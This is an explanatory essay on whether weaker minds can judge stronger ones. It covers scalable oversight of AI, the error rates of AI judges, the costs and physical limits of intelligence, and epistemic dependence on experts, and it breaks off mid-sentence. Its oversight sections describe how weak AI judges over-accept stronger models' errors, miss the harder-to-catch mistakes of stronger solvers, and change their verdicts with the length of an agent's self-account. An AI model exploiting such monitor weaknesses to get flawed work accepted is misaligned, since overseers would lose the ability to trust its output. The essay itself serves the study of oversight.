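# Can less capable minds reliably judge the decisions of more capable ones?

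## What it means to judge a more capable mind

People judge a more capable mind whenever they accept, reject or rank the decisions of someone who decides better than they do. A patient does this when choosing a surgeon, and so does a small firm when hiring an engineer whose work nobody else there understands. Philosophers have long asked whether such judgments can be any good. Economists took up the question while studying contracts, and AI researchers now study it as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

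To assess a decision fully, a judge would apparently have to see everything that makes it better than the alternatives, and a judge who saw all that could have made the decision alone. Aristotle considers a version of this problem in the third book of the *Politics* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, on Classical Wisdom). According to the objection he describes, the right person to judge a cure is another physician, and people who know geometry will choose a geometer correctly. By the same reasoning, ordinary citizens should neither elect magistrates nor call them to account.

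*The Greedy Doctor Problem*, an essay about a patient whose doctor cares only about fees, presents a similar modern argument, called Vinge's principle. Anyone who could predict a more intelligent agent's moves exactly could make those moves too, and would then be at least as intelligent. That seems right about prediction, but judging a decision is different, because the judge sees the decision after the agent has found it and sometimes sees the result. And while people depend on experts for much of what they believe, they also judge more capable people every day. Either they are wrong to think they can judge them, or the argument contains a mistake.

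*Capability* here means how well an agent decides in a given domain, for whatever reason, and the *judge* is the less capable party. Someone who hires an accountant can respond to the accountant's work in three ways. *Verification* is establishing that a particular answer is right by a check the client can carry out, such as adding up the columns of the tax return. *Deference* is believing something because the accountant believes it, such as that a deduction is lawful. *Delegation* is letting the accountant make a choice, such as how to answer the tax office. A client can delegate without deferring, by leaving the choice to the accountant while privately thinking it mistaken. Likewise, someone can accept that people should defer to a superintelligence without agreeing to let it act for them.

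### Where the superiority comes from

The accountant may be better placed than the client because of information (the accountant has seen a ruling the client has not), training, time spent on the case, or raw capacity, meaning how much a mind can hold and work through at once. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) lists access to information, past experience, and mental or computational capacity among the ways people and machine-learning models differ in how they make decisions.

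Time can put even the more intelligent party at a disadvantage. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that solves a Sudoku and hands over only part of the grid. A smarter overseer may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to any full solution, because its own solutions mostly look different and it did not have the thoughts that led the agent to its answer. The overseer could check if the agent also showed the rest of the grid.

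That remedy works only for some gaps. An agent can share information, and a judge can sometimes get more time, but training takes years. An agent cannot transfer raw capacity, though tools may give a judge some of it. Experiments with AI systems suggest that the kind of gap matters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) had strong language models debate in front of weaker ones. The debates helped the weaker judges when the debaters had read a text that the judges had not, but gave mixed results in tasks without such an information gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore chose debaters that outscored their AI judges on general benchmarks and gave the debaters no privileged access to the right answers. They acknowledged that benchmark scores are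 a limited measure of the gap.

Everyday examples rarely isolate differences in raw capacity. A cardiologist has seen the scan, trained for a decade and spent an hour on the case, but is probably not a vastly more powerful thinker than the patient. Most of what is known about laypeople and experts therefore concerns gaps in information, training and time, and it may not apply to an agent whose advantage is mainly capacity.

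### What the judge has to do

"Judging" also covers several tasks, and a person can be good at one and very bad at another. A judge may have to choose whom to trust before seeing any decision, rank the available options, find errors in a piece of work, or accept or reject a single decision on its merits.

A person can judge the results of decisions without being able to judge the decisions themselves. In chess, the outcome of a game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move, as Huyen observes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. A spectator with a list of results can pick the stronger player without knowing whether the last move was a blunder.

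*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) separates ranking, which selects the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate against a standard. Ranking needs no standard, but it selects a bad candidate when all of them are bad. It also isn't reliably easier than verification in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compares two ways of picking one answer from a model's many attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, taking the answer with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for picking among answers that AI judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, using a single judge's verdict did better, at 46–49% against about 43% for the top score.

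Error-finding is also lopsided because one real error is enough to reject a proof, while failing to find any is weak grounds for accepting it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in mathematics, one of the weaker judges, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the great majority of steps correct no matter who wrote them. It therefore appeared excellent at judging correct steps but could not identify the errors in stronger models' work.

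### Reliability as two rates

A single accuracy score hides that sort of failure. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the agent's mistakes. Measuring reliability therefore takes two numbers: how often the judge accepts good decisions, and how often it rejects bad ones. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls the corresponding errors over-rejection and over-acceptance. If an AI system learns from the judge's verdicts, over-acceptance rewards bad work, while over-rejection only slows learning.

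A reviewer's rate of wrongly rejecting correct decisions can also rise without any change in its rate of catching errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The reviewers were always shown the evidence of the breach, but the recommender's account of its own checking varied in detail. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors throughout. But as the accounts grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible reviewer wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

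For example, if an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 95% right, it makes 50 errors. A judge that catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the good decisions will reject 35 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 good decisions.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Errors | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Of the 870 accepted decisions, 15 are wrong. That is about 1.7%, compared with the agent's own error rate of 5%, so the judge looks useful. But the judge must then decide the 130 rejected cases alone, and with 60% accuracy it gets 78 right. That makes 855 + 78 = 933 good decisions out of 1,000, or 93.3%, while the agent without a judge would have managed 95%.

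The loss comes from the 130 rejected cases, where the agent had been right in 95, about 73%, and the judge was right in only 60%. Overruling the agent helps only if the judge is more accurate than the agent on the rejected cases. Catching more errors would not have been enough here. A judge who caught all 50 errors but still rejected 95 good decisions would have 145 cases to decide and would get 87 of them right, for an overall accuracy of 94.2%, still below the agent's 95%. Rejecting fewer good decisions would help more. With the original 70% catch rate, the judge breaks even when it wrongly rejects about 5.5% of the good decisions.

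Even 60% may be too generous to the judge. If the decision is yes or no, and rejecting one answer means adopting the other, only the 35 real errors come out right and the total falls to 890.

Sometimes rejected cases need no further decision, as when a bank declines a loan. Then the judge has given up 95 good decisions to prevent 35 errors, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 2.7 times what a good decision brings in. If doing nothing counts as failure, rejecting decisions can only reduce the number of successes. Iyengar gives a real example from software repair, where an AI agent with one attempt per task fixed 32.5% of the faults. When an AI judge screened the agent's patches, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

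### Sending rejected work back

More decisions end up both right and accepted if the rejected ones go back to the agent. Suppose each new try is independent of the last. A try is both right and accepted with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so a second try adds about 111 of the 130 returned cases, raising the total from 855 to about 966. A third try raises it to about 981. Iyengar gives the general formula: after *N* tries, the chance of ending with a correct, accepted answer is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *a* is the chance that a try is right and accepted (0.855) and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.87). This chance can never exceed *a*/*s*, about 98.3%, which is the share of accepted decisions that are right. Retries cannot remove wrong decisions that have already been accepted, and Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about program tests.

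It is generous to assume that repeated attempts are independent. At the opposite extreme, the agent always succeeds on 950 cases and always fails on the other 50. The judge has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer on each attempt, so it eventually accepts one in all 50 cases, and overall accuracy is back at 95%. Real agents fall in between. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old language model, solved the average problem in a mathematics set 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It solved only 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems.

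The 70% in the example is also less solid than it looks, because it describes this judge facing this agent. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models as both solvers and judges and found that the errors of strong solvers were harder to catch than those of weak ones. How often a judge recognised correct answers depended mostly on the problem, and fell as problems got harder. Fixed program tests show the same drift: in Iyengar's data they passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. (Weak models can still have the dirtier accepted pile, as Stroebl and colleagues found, since they write so many more wrong programs to begin with.)

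People seem to face a similar problem. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 volunteers pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but fewer of those that had survived the software's stricter settings. A judge should therefore be tested on the agent's own errors, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains for AI systems. A judge who does well on mistakes that were planted or taken from elsewhere may do much worse on the ones this agent makes.

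### The pessimistic argument

With these distinctions in hand, the opening puzzle can take a stricter form:

1. The better decisions of a more capable agent rest on considerations that the judge cannot follow.
2. To judge a decision, one must follow the considerations on which it rests.
3. So the judge cannot judge those decisions.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The plausibility of the first premise depends on why the agent is more capable. If the agent only has more information or has had more time, the judge can often catch up, and the premise is then false. The premise is most plausible when the agent has greater raw capacity, but even then it does not cover every decision, since some good ideas are hard to find but easy to understand.

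The second premise has support. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models AI judges mathematically on the hypothesis that "to grade, one must first be able to answer", though only for questions with a single right answer and for judges with no outside evidence. Psychologists have a similar idea about people. According to the University of Michigan's *why we think we know more than we do*, David Dunning and Justin Kruger tested students on humour, logic and grammar. In some of the studies, students in the bottom quarter put themselves around the 60th percentile when they were near the 10th. Dunning and Kruger explained that performing well and judging performance draw on overlapping skills. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of research in this line, extends the point to judging others, arguing that most people also fail to recognise genius and superior ideas.

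However, judging and solving skill overlap less than the premise requires. Zhou and colleagues found that judging skill generally rose with solving skill, but it levelled off on easy problems, and on hard ones better solvers were not consistently better judges. A mind that could not judge at all would accept good and bad decisions equally often. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) includes a small model that comes fairly close. When it graded questions about solar-cell materials without an answer key, it accepted 58% of the wrong answers and about 78% of the right ones. Nobody should rely on such a poor judge alone, but its verdicts still carry a little information. A stronger judge in the same tests accepted 11% of the wrong answers and 69% of the right ones.

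Most replies to the pessimist reject the second premise by pointing to something other than the agent's reasons that the judge can use. Aristotle replied partly that a crowd can pool what its members know, and partly that the user of a house, who goes by results, judges it better than the builder does. A judge can also go by credentials, which record the verdict of people who could follow the reasoning, or by incentives, if the agent stands to lose from deciding badly. In some fields the agent can supply a proof whose every step the judge can check. Where no such proof exists, the judge may be able to hire a second expert to argue against the first.

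## What greater intelligence costs and when it is worth having

People have to judge more capable minds largely because capability takes energy, time and training, so most people have little of it in most domains. If it took none of these, a patient could become as good as the cardiologist and check the diagnosis alone. Some people also take these requirements as evidence that no mind could be vastly more capable than a human one, in which case the hardest kind of judging would never come up. Whether this much bigger claim holds depends on what the requirements are and who has to meet them.

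### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. In newborns the share is 65%, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Other animals' brains use a smaller share. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts it at 9–13% in chimpanzees, and *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* reports about 8% in mice, whose brains take up a similar fraction of the body to human brains.

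An animal has to get that energy from food. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20–40 billion neurons and may spend up to eight hours a day foraging. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that humans could support 86 billion only because their ancestors learned to cook, which gets more calories out of the same food.

Adding neurons also brings smaller gains as a brain grows. Larger brains need longer connections, and signals take longer to travel along them. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. Smaller neurons would sit closer together, but below a certain size their fibres fire by accident, because a single channel opening at random in the cell membrane can set off a pulse. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that "a law of diminishing returns" very likely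 applies to adding brain cells. In an earlier version of the article, Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin also expects diminishing returns and doubts that brains face any hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

### Breeding cleverer animals

Breeding experiments are a better way to study the drawbacks of greater intelligence than comparisons between species, since a mouse and a human differ in so much else. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body length. They could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, so they let pairs breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and continued each line with the offspring of parents at the extremes. They did this in three separate populations, each starting with 75 breeding pairs.

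After two generations, the brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% larger than those in the small-brained lines. Large-brained females were better at learning whether two or four symbols led to food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and their first broods contained about 19% fewer young.

Not everyone accepts that the fish had become cleverer. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the link between larger brains and better learning, which Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. By the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, researchers tested females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded option kept switching, and found that a fish's brain size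 did not predict its learning strategy.

The evidence for these costs has held up better. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) looked for ways large-brained guppies might make up for their smaller guts. The fish were no keener to feed and digested their food no better, and young large-brained females grew more slowly at first. Even so, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello warned in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* against extending the conclusion beyond guppies.

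In 2003, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that fruit flies bred to learn better had larvae that competed worse than those of unselected flies when food was short. To breed these flies, they let them choose between orange and pineapple jelly as a place to lay eggs, with one jelly made bitter with quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter fruit between generations, so a fixed preference for orange would not have helped. The flies became better learners over dozens of generations.

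Better learning had drawbacks for adult flies too. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies selected for learning had lives about 15% shorter than unselected flies. Flies selected for long life also learned almost 40% worse when young.

Other experiments found little or no disadvantage. Parasitic wasps selected for fast learning lived as long and laid as many eggs as others, according to *What are the costs of learning?*. Their learning ability faded after the selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that the measurements did not detect. Guppies selected for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, had no reported reduction in gut size or number of offspring, and their shoals decided faster how to avoid a model predator, according to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*.

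So the drawbacks of greater intelligence vary, even within one species, and whether the benefits outweigh them also depends on the environment. *The quick are the dead* recounts that the large-brained guppies had fewer young but survived better when housed with predators. In its own study, pheasants released into the wild lived longer if they were slow to reverse something they had learned. *Slowly but Surely* reports that primate species with larger brains mature later but lose fewer of their young.

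### Why more is not always better

These animals became better learners within a few dozen generations at most, so the genetic variation they needed must already have existed. Psychologists interested in drugs that sharpen attention have asked why natural selection had not already used that variation. Part of their answer is that more of a mental trait can make performance worse, regardless of how many calories it uses.

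Concentration, for example, can last too long. Suppose the payoff from spending *t* seconds on a task is 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), which rises quickly and then flattens, and that switching to a similar task takes five seconds. A person gets the most done by switching after about 2.9 seconds, and only half as much by concentrating for fifteen seconds at a time. A drug that lengthens concentration therefore helps people who switch too early and harms people who already stay about long enough. Some trials fit this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher ones. In a word-association test by Farah and colleagues (2009), amphetamine helped weak performers and hurt strong ones.

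Gains in one ability can also weaken another. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man, Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces because he remembered every change of expression, so each face looked different every time.

If selection has already balanced two traits, improving one further will by definition lose more than it gains. But selection struck that balance for the environment in which the species evolved. A trade-off that was bad for a forager might be excellent for someone who works in a library and buys food at a shop.

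### Physical limits on any mind

Machines aren't limited by skull size or the need to forage, but the laws of physics still require a minimum amount of energy for some operations. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit, which means resetting a memory cell to zero regardless of what it held before, releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Sandberg, 1999, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*).

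Brains use far more energy than this minimum. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum. Even if all 86 billion neurons fired 100 times a second, near the top of their range, there would be enough energy for about 800 million erasures per pulse. A pulse surely does more than erase one bit, but probably not 800 million times more.

A computer can go below Landauer's minimum if it erases nothing. In reversible computing, every step keeps enough information for the machine to run backwards. Such a machine could not avoid erasure completely, because correcting an error turns several possible faulty states into one correct state, which loses information. Sandberg adds that a mind dealing with the outside world also takes in information that it cannot always undo.

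In practice heat is the more serious problem, because a solid object produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface. If a sphere gives off P watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating into space, its radius can be at most 3σT⁴/P, where T is the highest temperature it can stand and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, works this out for several materials. A sphere that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could be 2 km in radius before it melted, at about 3,600 kelvin. With 100 watts in every cubic centimetre, which is slightly above what current processors produce, the limit is 29 cm. (By the same formula, brain tissue at body temperature could form a ball of only about 11 cm. Real brains have blood to carry the heat away.)

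Pumped coolant, large radiators and slower running all raise these limits. In the essay's example, slowing one kind of circuit to 3% of its full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold. The radius of the largest possible sphere then grows from 470 metres to 470 kilometres, and the sphere does about 30 million times as much computing in total.

A mind the size of the Earth would have trouble coordinating its parts. Light takes about 42.5 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter (12,742 km ÷ 299,792 km/s). For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that is about 42,500 seconds of subjective time, or nearly 12 hours. A message from one side to the other and its reply would take nearly a subjective day.

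But such a mind need not be the size of the Earth. A human mind takes a few hundred milliseconds to act as a whole, and Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind at normal speed could extend over 30,000 km before signal delays slowed it down. At a million times the speed, it could still be 30 metres across, with room for about ten million human brains. Heat would limit its size much sooner if it used as much energy per operation as a brain, since each litre would give off about 14 megawatts. A fast, large mind would have to use far less energy per operation than neurons do, and Landauer's minimum is easily low enough to allow that.

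Sandberg also sketches a much larger machine called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere 9,000 km in radius with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It might perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second. At its working temperature of 4 kelvin, it can shed only enough heat for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second, so all but about one in every 4 × 10¹⁶ operations would have to be reversible. A 1,350-metre-thick layer of processors surrounds an interior that is nearly all wiring. A signal takes tens of billions of processor cycles to cross from one side to the other.

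Zeus could hardly think as a single unit at full speed. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* suggests a hierarchy for such cases, in which small subsystems work quickly on their own and exchange messages more slowly to form the larger mind. Similarly, fast local systems in human brains handle most of perception and movement, while slower ones step in when needed.

### When thinking stops paying

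Whatever thinking costs, a mind should do more of it only if the result is likely to be worth the price. The statistician I. J. Good proposed analysing reasoning in this way, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked the idea out in 1991. They defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the chosen act minus the cost of the thinking. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024):

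VOC(*c*) = E[max U(*a* | *b′*)] − max U(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here *b* is what the agent believes now, and *b′* is what it will believe after carrying out the computation *c*. U(*a*) is the expected benefit of an act *a*, and each maximum is the expected benefit of the act that looks best at that point. E is the average over the conclusions the agent might reach, since it cannot know in advance which one it will reach. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

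Thinking that cannot change the choice is therefore worth nothing, however much the agent learns from it. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two designs. One will save $1,000 more than the other, and at the start each seems equally likely to be the better one. The engineer can do rough calculations, each of which costs $20 of working time and independently has a 70% chance of pointing to the better design. If the engineer decides in advance how many to do and then follows the majority, the results are as follows.

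| Calculations | Chance of choosing the better design | Expected gain over guessing | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $284 | $60 | $224 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $337 | $100 | $237 |
| 7 | 87.4% | $374 | $140 | $234 |
| 9 | 90.1% | $401 | $180 | $221 |

Thinking stops paying after five calculations. The sixth and seventh together add $37 and cost $40.

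The table leaves out even numbers of calculations because the last one would add nothing. A second calculation, for example, can only confirm the first or produce a tie, so stopping there loses the engineer $20. Yet the second and third together add $84 and cost $40, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would stop too early. *Learning to select computations* therefore defines the value of a computation to include the best continuation after it. The engineer can also do better by not fixing the number of calculations in advance. Stopping as soon as one design is three calculations ahead takes 6.4 calculations on average, gives the right choice 93% of the time and nets $299.

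Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and it can take more than it saves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a good reasoner who optimised thinking time perfectly would often do worse than one who didn't optimise it at all, although optimising it a little can work better than either.

A free adviser who is always right would be worth $500 to the engineer compared with guessing, and $201 compared with the engineer's own best effort. If the stakes were a thousand times higher, the engineer would do about thirty calculations rather than six and almost never choose wrongly, so the adviser would save only about $640 on a million-dollar decision.

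That result depends heavily on the assumption that each calculation is independent. If all the calculations instead rest on the same theory, and that theory is wrong in 30% of cases, repeating them does not help and the perfect adviser is worth $300,000. Greater intelligence is therefore worth most on important decisions where a weaker mind cannot make up the difference by taking longer. These decisions are also hard for a less capable judge to assess, because extra time does not help the judge either.

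### Predictions that intelligence barely improves

There are also problems on which a far more capable mind would do only slightly better. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by δ, then after a time *t* the forecast is off by about δe^(*t*/τ), where τ is the time in which an error grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which happens at

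*t* = τ ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring a thousand times more precisely replaces δ with δ/1000, which adds τ ln 1000, or about 6.9τ, to the useful life of the forecast. If τ is two days, that is about two more weeks. The next two weeks would require another thousandfold improvement, so a month of extra warning requires measurements a million times more precise. The gains may be even smaller for real weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so measuring ever finer detail adds less and less time.

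Forecasters may still be well short of this limit. AFP reported in November 2026 that an AI model's three-day hurricane forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. But once forecasters know the equations and can solve them accurately, even a superintelligence using the same measurements will forecast only slightly further ahead than they do.

An agent can often act well without a long forecast, though. A helmsman sailing from Lisbon to New York doesn't need to predict every wave, only to correct course whenever the ship drifts. A more capable agent may make such corrections better, or may choose a plan whose success doesn't depend on the weather. Chaos therefore limits how well anyone can answer certain questions much more than it limits how well anyone can decide.

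### Why a few experts can be enough

If extra capability is worth having for some problems and not others, it makes sense to use it selectively. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers face both common and rare problems. Learning to solve more kinds of problem takes more effort, but workers who are stuck can ask someone else, which takes up that person's time. The best arrangement in the model is a pyramid. Workers at the bottom learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up, and each layer above deals with rarer problems and contains fewer people.

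Suppose every worker meets one problem a day, worth $500 if solved, and an ordinary worker can solve 80% of them. Training a person to expert level costs the equivalent of an extra $100 a day and raises the figure to 98%. With no experts, output is worth $400 per person per day. If everybody trains, it is worth $490, but only $390 after the cost of training. Now suppose an expert who only answers questions can deal with ten a day. Fifty ordinary workers together meet ten problems a day that they can't solve, so one expert can serve all fifty, and the net output rises to $478 for each of the 51 people.

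The gain disappears if answering questions takes too much of the expert's time. If each question took a whole day, one expert could serve only five workers and net output would be about $392 each, so it would be better to leave the hard problems unsolved.

When it becomes easier to ask experts, workers learn less and refer more questions to them, which widens the gap between the two groups. A technology that makes expert answers easy to get may therefore leave workers less able to assess those answers. Making expertise easier to acquire has the opposite effect, and workers solve more problems themselves.

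Garicano assumes that workers know which problems are beyond them and that an expert's answers can be relied on. These assumptions may be close enough to true in a factory, where people can see whether a repaired machine runs. They are less safe for a patient or an investor. The weak students in Dunning and Kruger's studies rated themselves above average, so they would not have referred many of their problems to an expert. Garicano's model explains why people need experts whose work they could not do themselves, but not how they could tell whether an expert is good.

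### From costs to limits

Some argue that minds far beyond the human level are probably impossible, or at least not worth building, because intelligence requires a lot of resources, has diminishing returns, and never rose above the human level in hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

Many of the limits on greater intelligence apply only to animals. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the food its owner can find. Computers don't have these limits, and a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds could have components ten million times faster than neurons, could send signals between them about two million times faster, and would not have to fit into a skull. A trained program can also be copied, so its owner can pay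 for the training once and run it in thousands of places, whereas each animal has to grow and train its own brain from the beginning.

Diminishing returns are a better argument, but they usually apply when only one ingredient changes. For example, Scientific American reports that doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only about 60% more neurons, because the neurons grow too. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh 45 kg. In primates, however, most neurons stay small as the brain grows, and the human brain weighs 1.4 kg. Someone who had studied only rodents could have concluded from sound measurements that a brain like ours was impossible.

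Something comparable seems to be happening in AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven recent growth in what models can do more than additional computing power has. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable at the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, reaching a given level of capability takes one thirty-sixth as much computing power two years later. Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find out which algorithms are better. But we can't infer the limit of what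 a machine could do from how much computing power today's methods need.

Different ways of adding capability can bring different returns. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person sped up tenfold could find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one. So if hiring more people brings a poor return, we can infer little about the return on faster or better thinkers.

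Physics limits how intelligent a mind can be, but those limits are far above the human brain. On some tasks, more intelligence stops helping much sooner, because nobody can forecast a chaotic system very far ahead or improve on a choice that is already right. For example, a mind vastly more capable than a person's could still be no better at noughts and crosses.

### Judging across a gap in cost

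These costs help explain why minds of very different capability live side by side. A guppy in a stream without predators may do better with a smaller brain and a larger gut. A company with one expert for fifty workers may earn more than a company of experts. The less capable party hasn't failed, and there is no reason to expect the difference to disappear over time. When people and animals use their resources sensibly, some will normally end up judging minds more capable than their own.

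Differences in intelligence between people stay within a certain range partly because all human brains use similar amounts of energy and take similar lengths of time to train. Machines have neither restriction, so the human range is no guide to how far a machine might exceed it.

Cheaper capability would also help the judge, at least if the judge is a machine. At a sixfold gain each year, a company could run today's best model as a checker in two years for a small fraction of its current cost. But the agents it has to check would have improved by then, so a cheap judge may always be a year or two behind. The lag matters because stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found.

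A human judge cannot buy a larger brain, but cheap and capable tools could make up some of the difference in ability if the judge can tell when a tool is right.

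## How people already depend on experts they cannot check

People often rely on experts without being able to tell whether the experts are right. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study on it, and many could not tell a good study from a bad one. Philosophers call it *epistemic dependence* when someone holds a belief but only other people have or understand the evidence for it. If such beliefs can be reasonable, a less capable mind can sometimes make good use of a more capable mind's conclusions without following the reasoning.

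### Trusting reasons one does not have

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can rationally believe experts whose work they cannot check. Suppose a cancer researcher has good evidence that a drug does not work, and a patient has none. The patient may still have good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons, perhaps because the patient knows that the researcher has studied the drug for years. Hardwig concludes that it is rational for the patient to believe the researcher, even if the patient could never do the research and can neither assess nor understand it. Otherwise, he argues, most of what people believe in a complex society would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their society learned more.

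Hardwig goes further and argues that B usually should not form an independent opinion. B can raise objections, but only someone with A's training can tell whether they are any good, so B may have to drop an objection that still seems convincing. If B asks other doctors about A, B then depends on those doctors too. B may refuse to believe A if there are signs that A is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. If even the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgment where possible.

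Hardwig offers a partial answer to the pessimistic argument. He grants that laypeople cannot verify what experts tell them, but argues that deferring to experts can be rational anyway. Whether it is rational then depends on the layperson's reasons for trusting the expert, and a patient who picks a fraud may have reasons that seem as good as those of a patient who picks a competent doctor.

### An experiment nobody could do alone

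Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, on short-lived particles called charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 promising events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the analysis.

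So a single physicist would have needed more than 160 years, and Bugg expected better measurements to replace these within three years. The work also required more expertise than one physicist had. The authors had different specialities, and many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. They were all experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

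If knowing something requires having the evidence for it, then perhaps nobody knew that the result was right, and much of modern science is not knowledge. Hardwig finds that hard to accept. The alternative is that people can know things without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Hardwig also suggests keeping the link between knowledge and evidence by saying that the community knows the result, even though no individual physicist does.

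### Whether an expert's word is evidence

This dilemma assumes that a colleague's word is not itself evidence. Hardwig defends that assumption by pointing out that the case for a claim gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence for it. Also, a chain of people who trust one another establishes nothing unless someone at the end of it has examined the evidence.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this, arguing that if B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe something, then B has evidence for it too. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, reaches the same conclusion using probabilities. On this account, one fact is evidence for another if learning the first should make a person more confident of the second. Suppose a layperson gives a claim about black holes a 30% chance of being true, and an astrophysicist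 would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Once the astrophysicist asserts it, the layperson should raise that 30% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

Moretti has to be careful here, because support does not always pass along a chain. Learning that a playing card is black makes it likelier to be the ace of spades, and the ace of spades is certainly an ace, but black cards are no likelier than red ones to be aces. Let E be the fact that the expert asserts P, and K the fact that the expert has strong evidence for P. E is evidence for P if three conditions hold:

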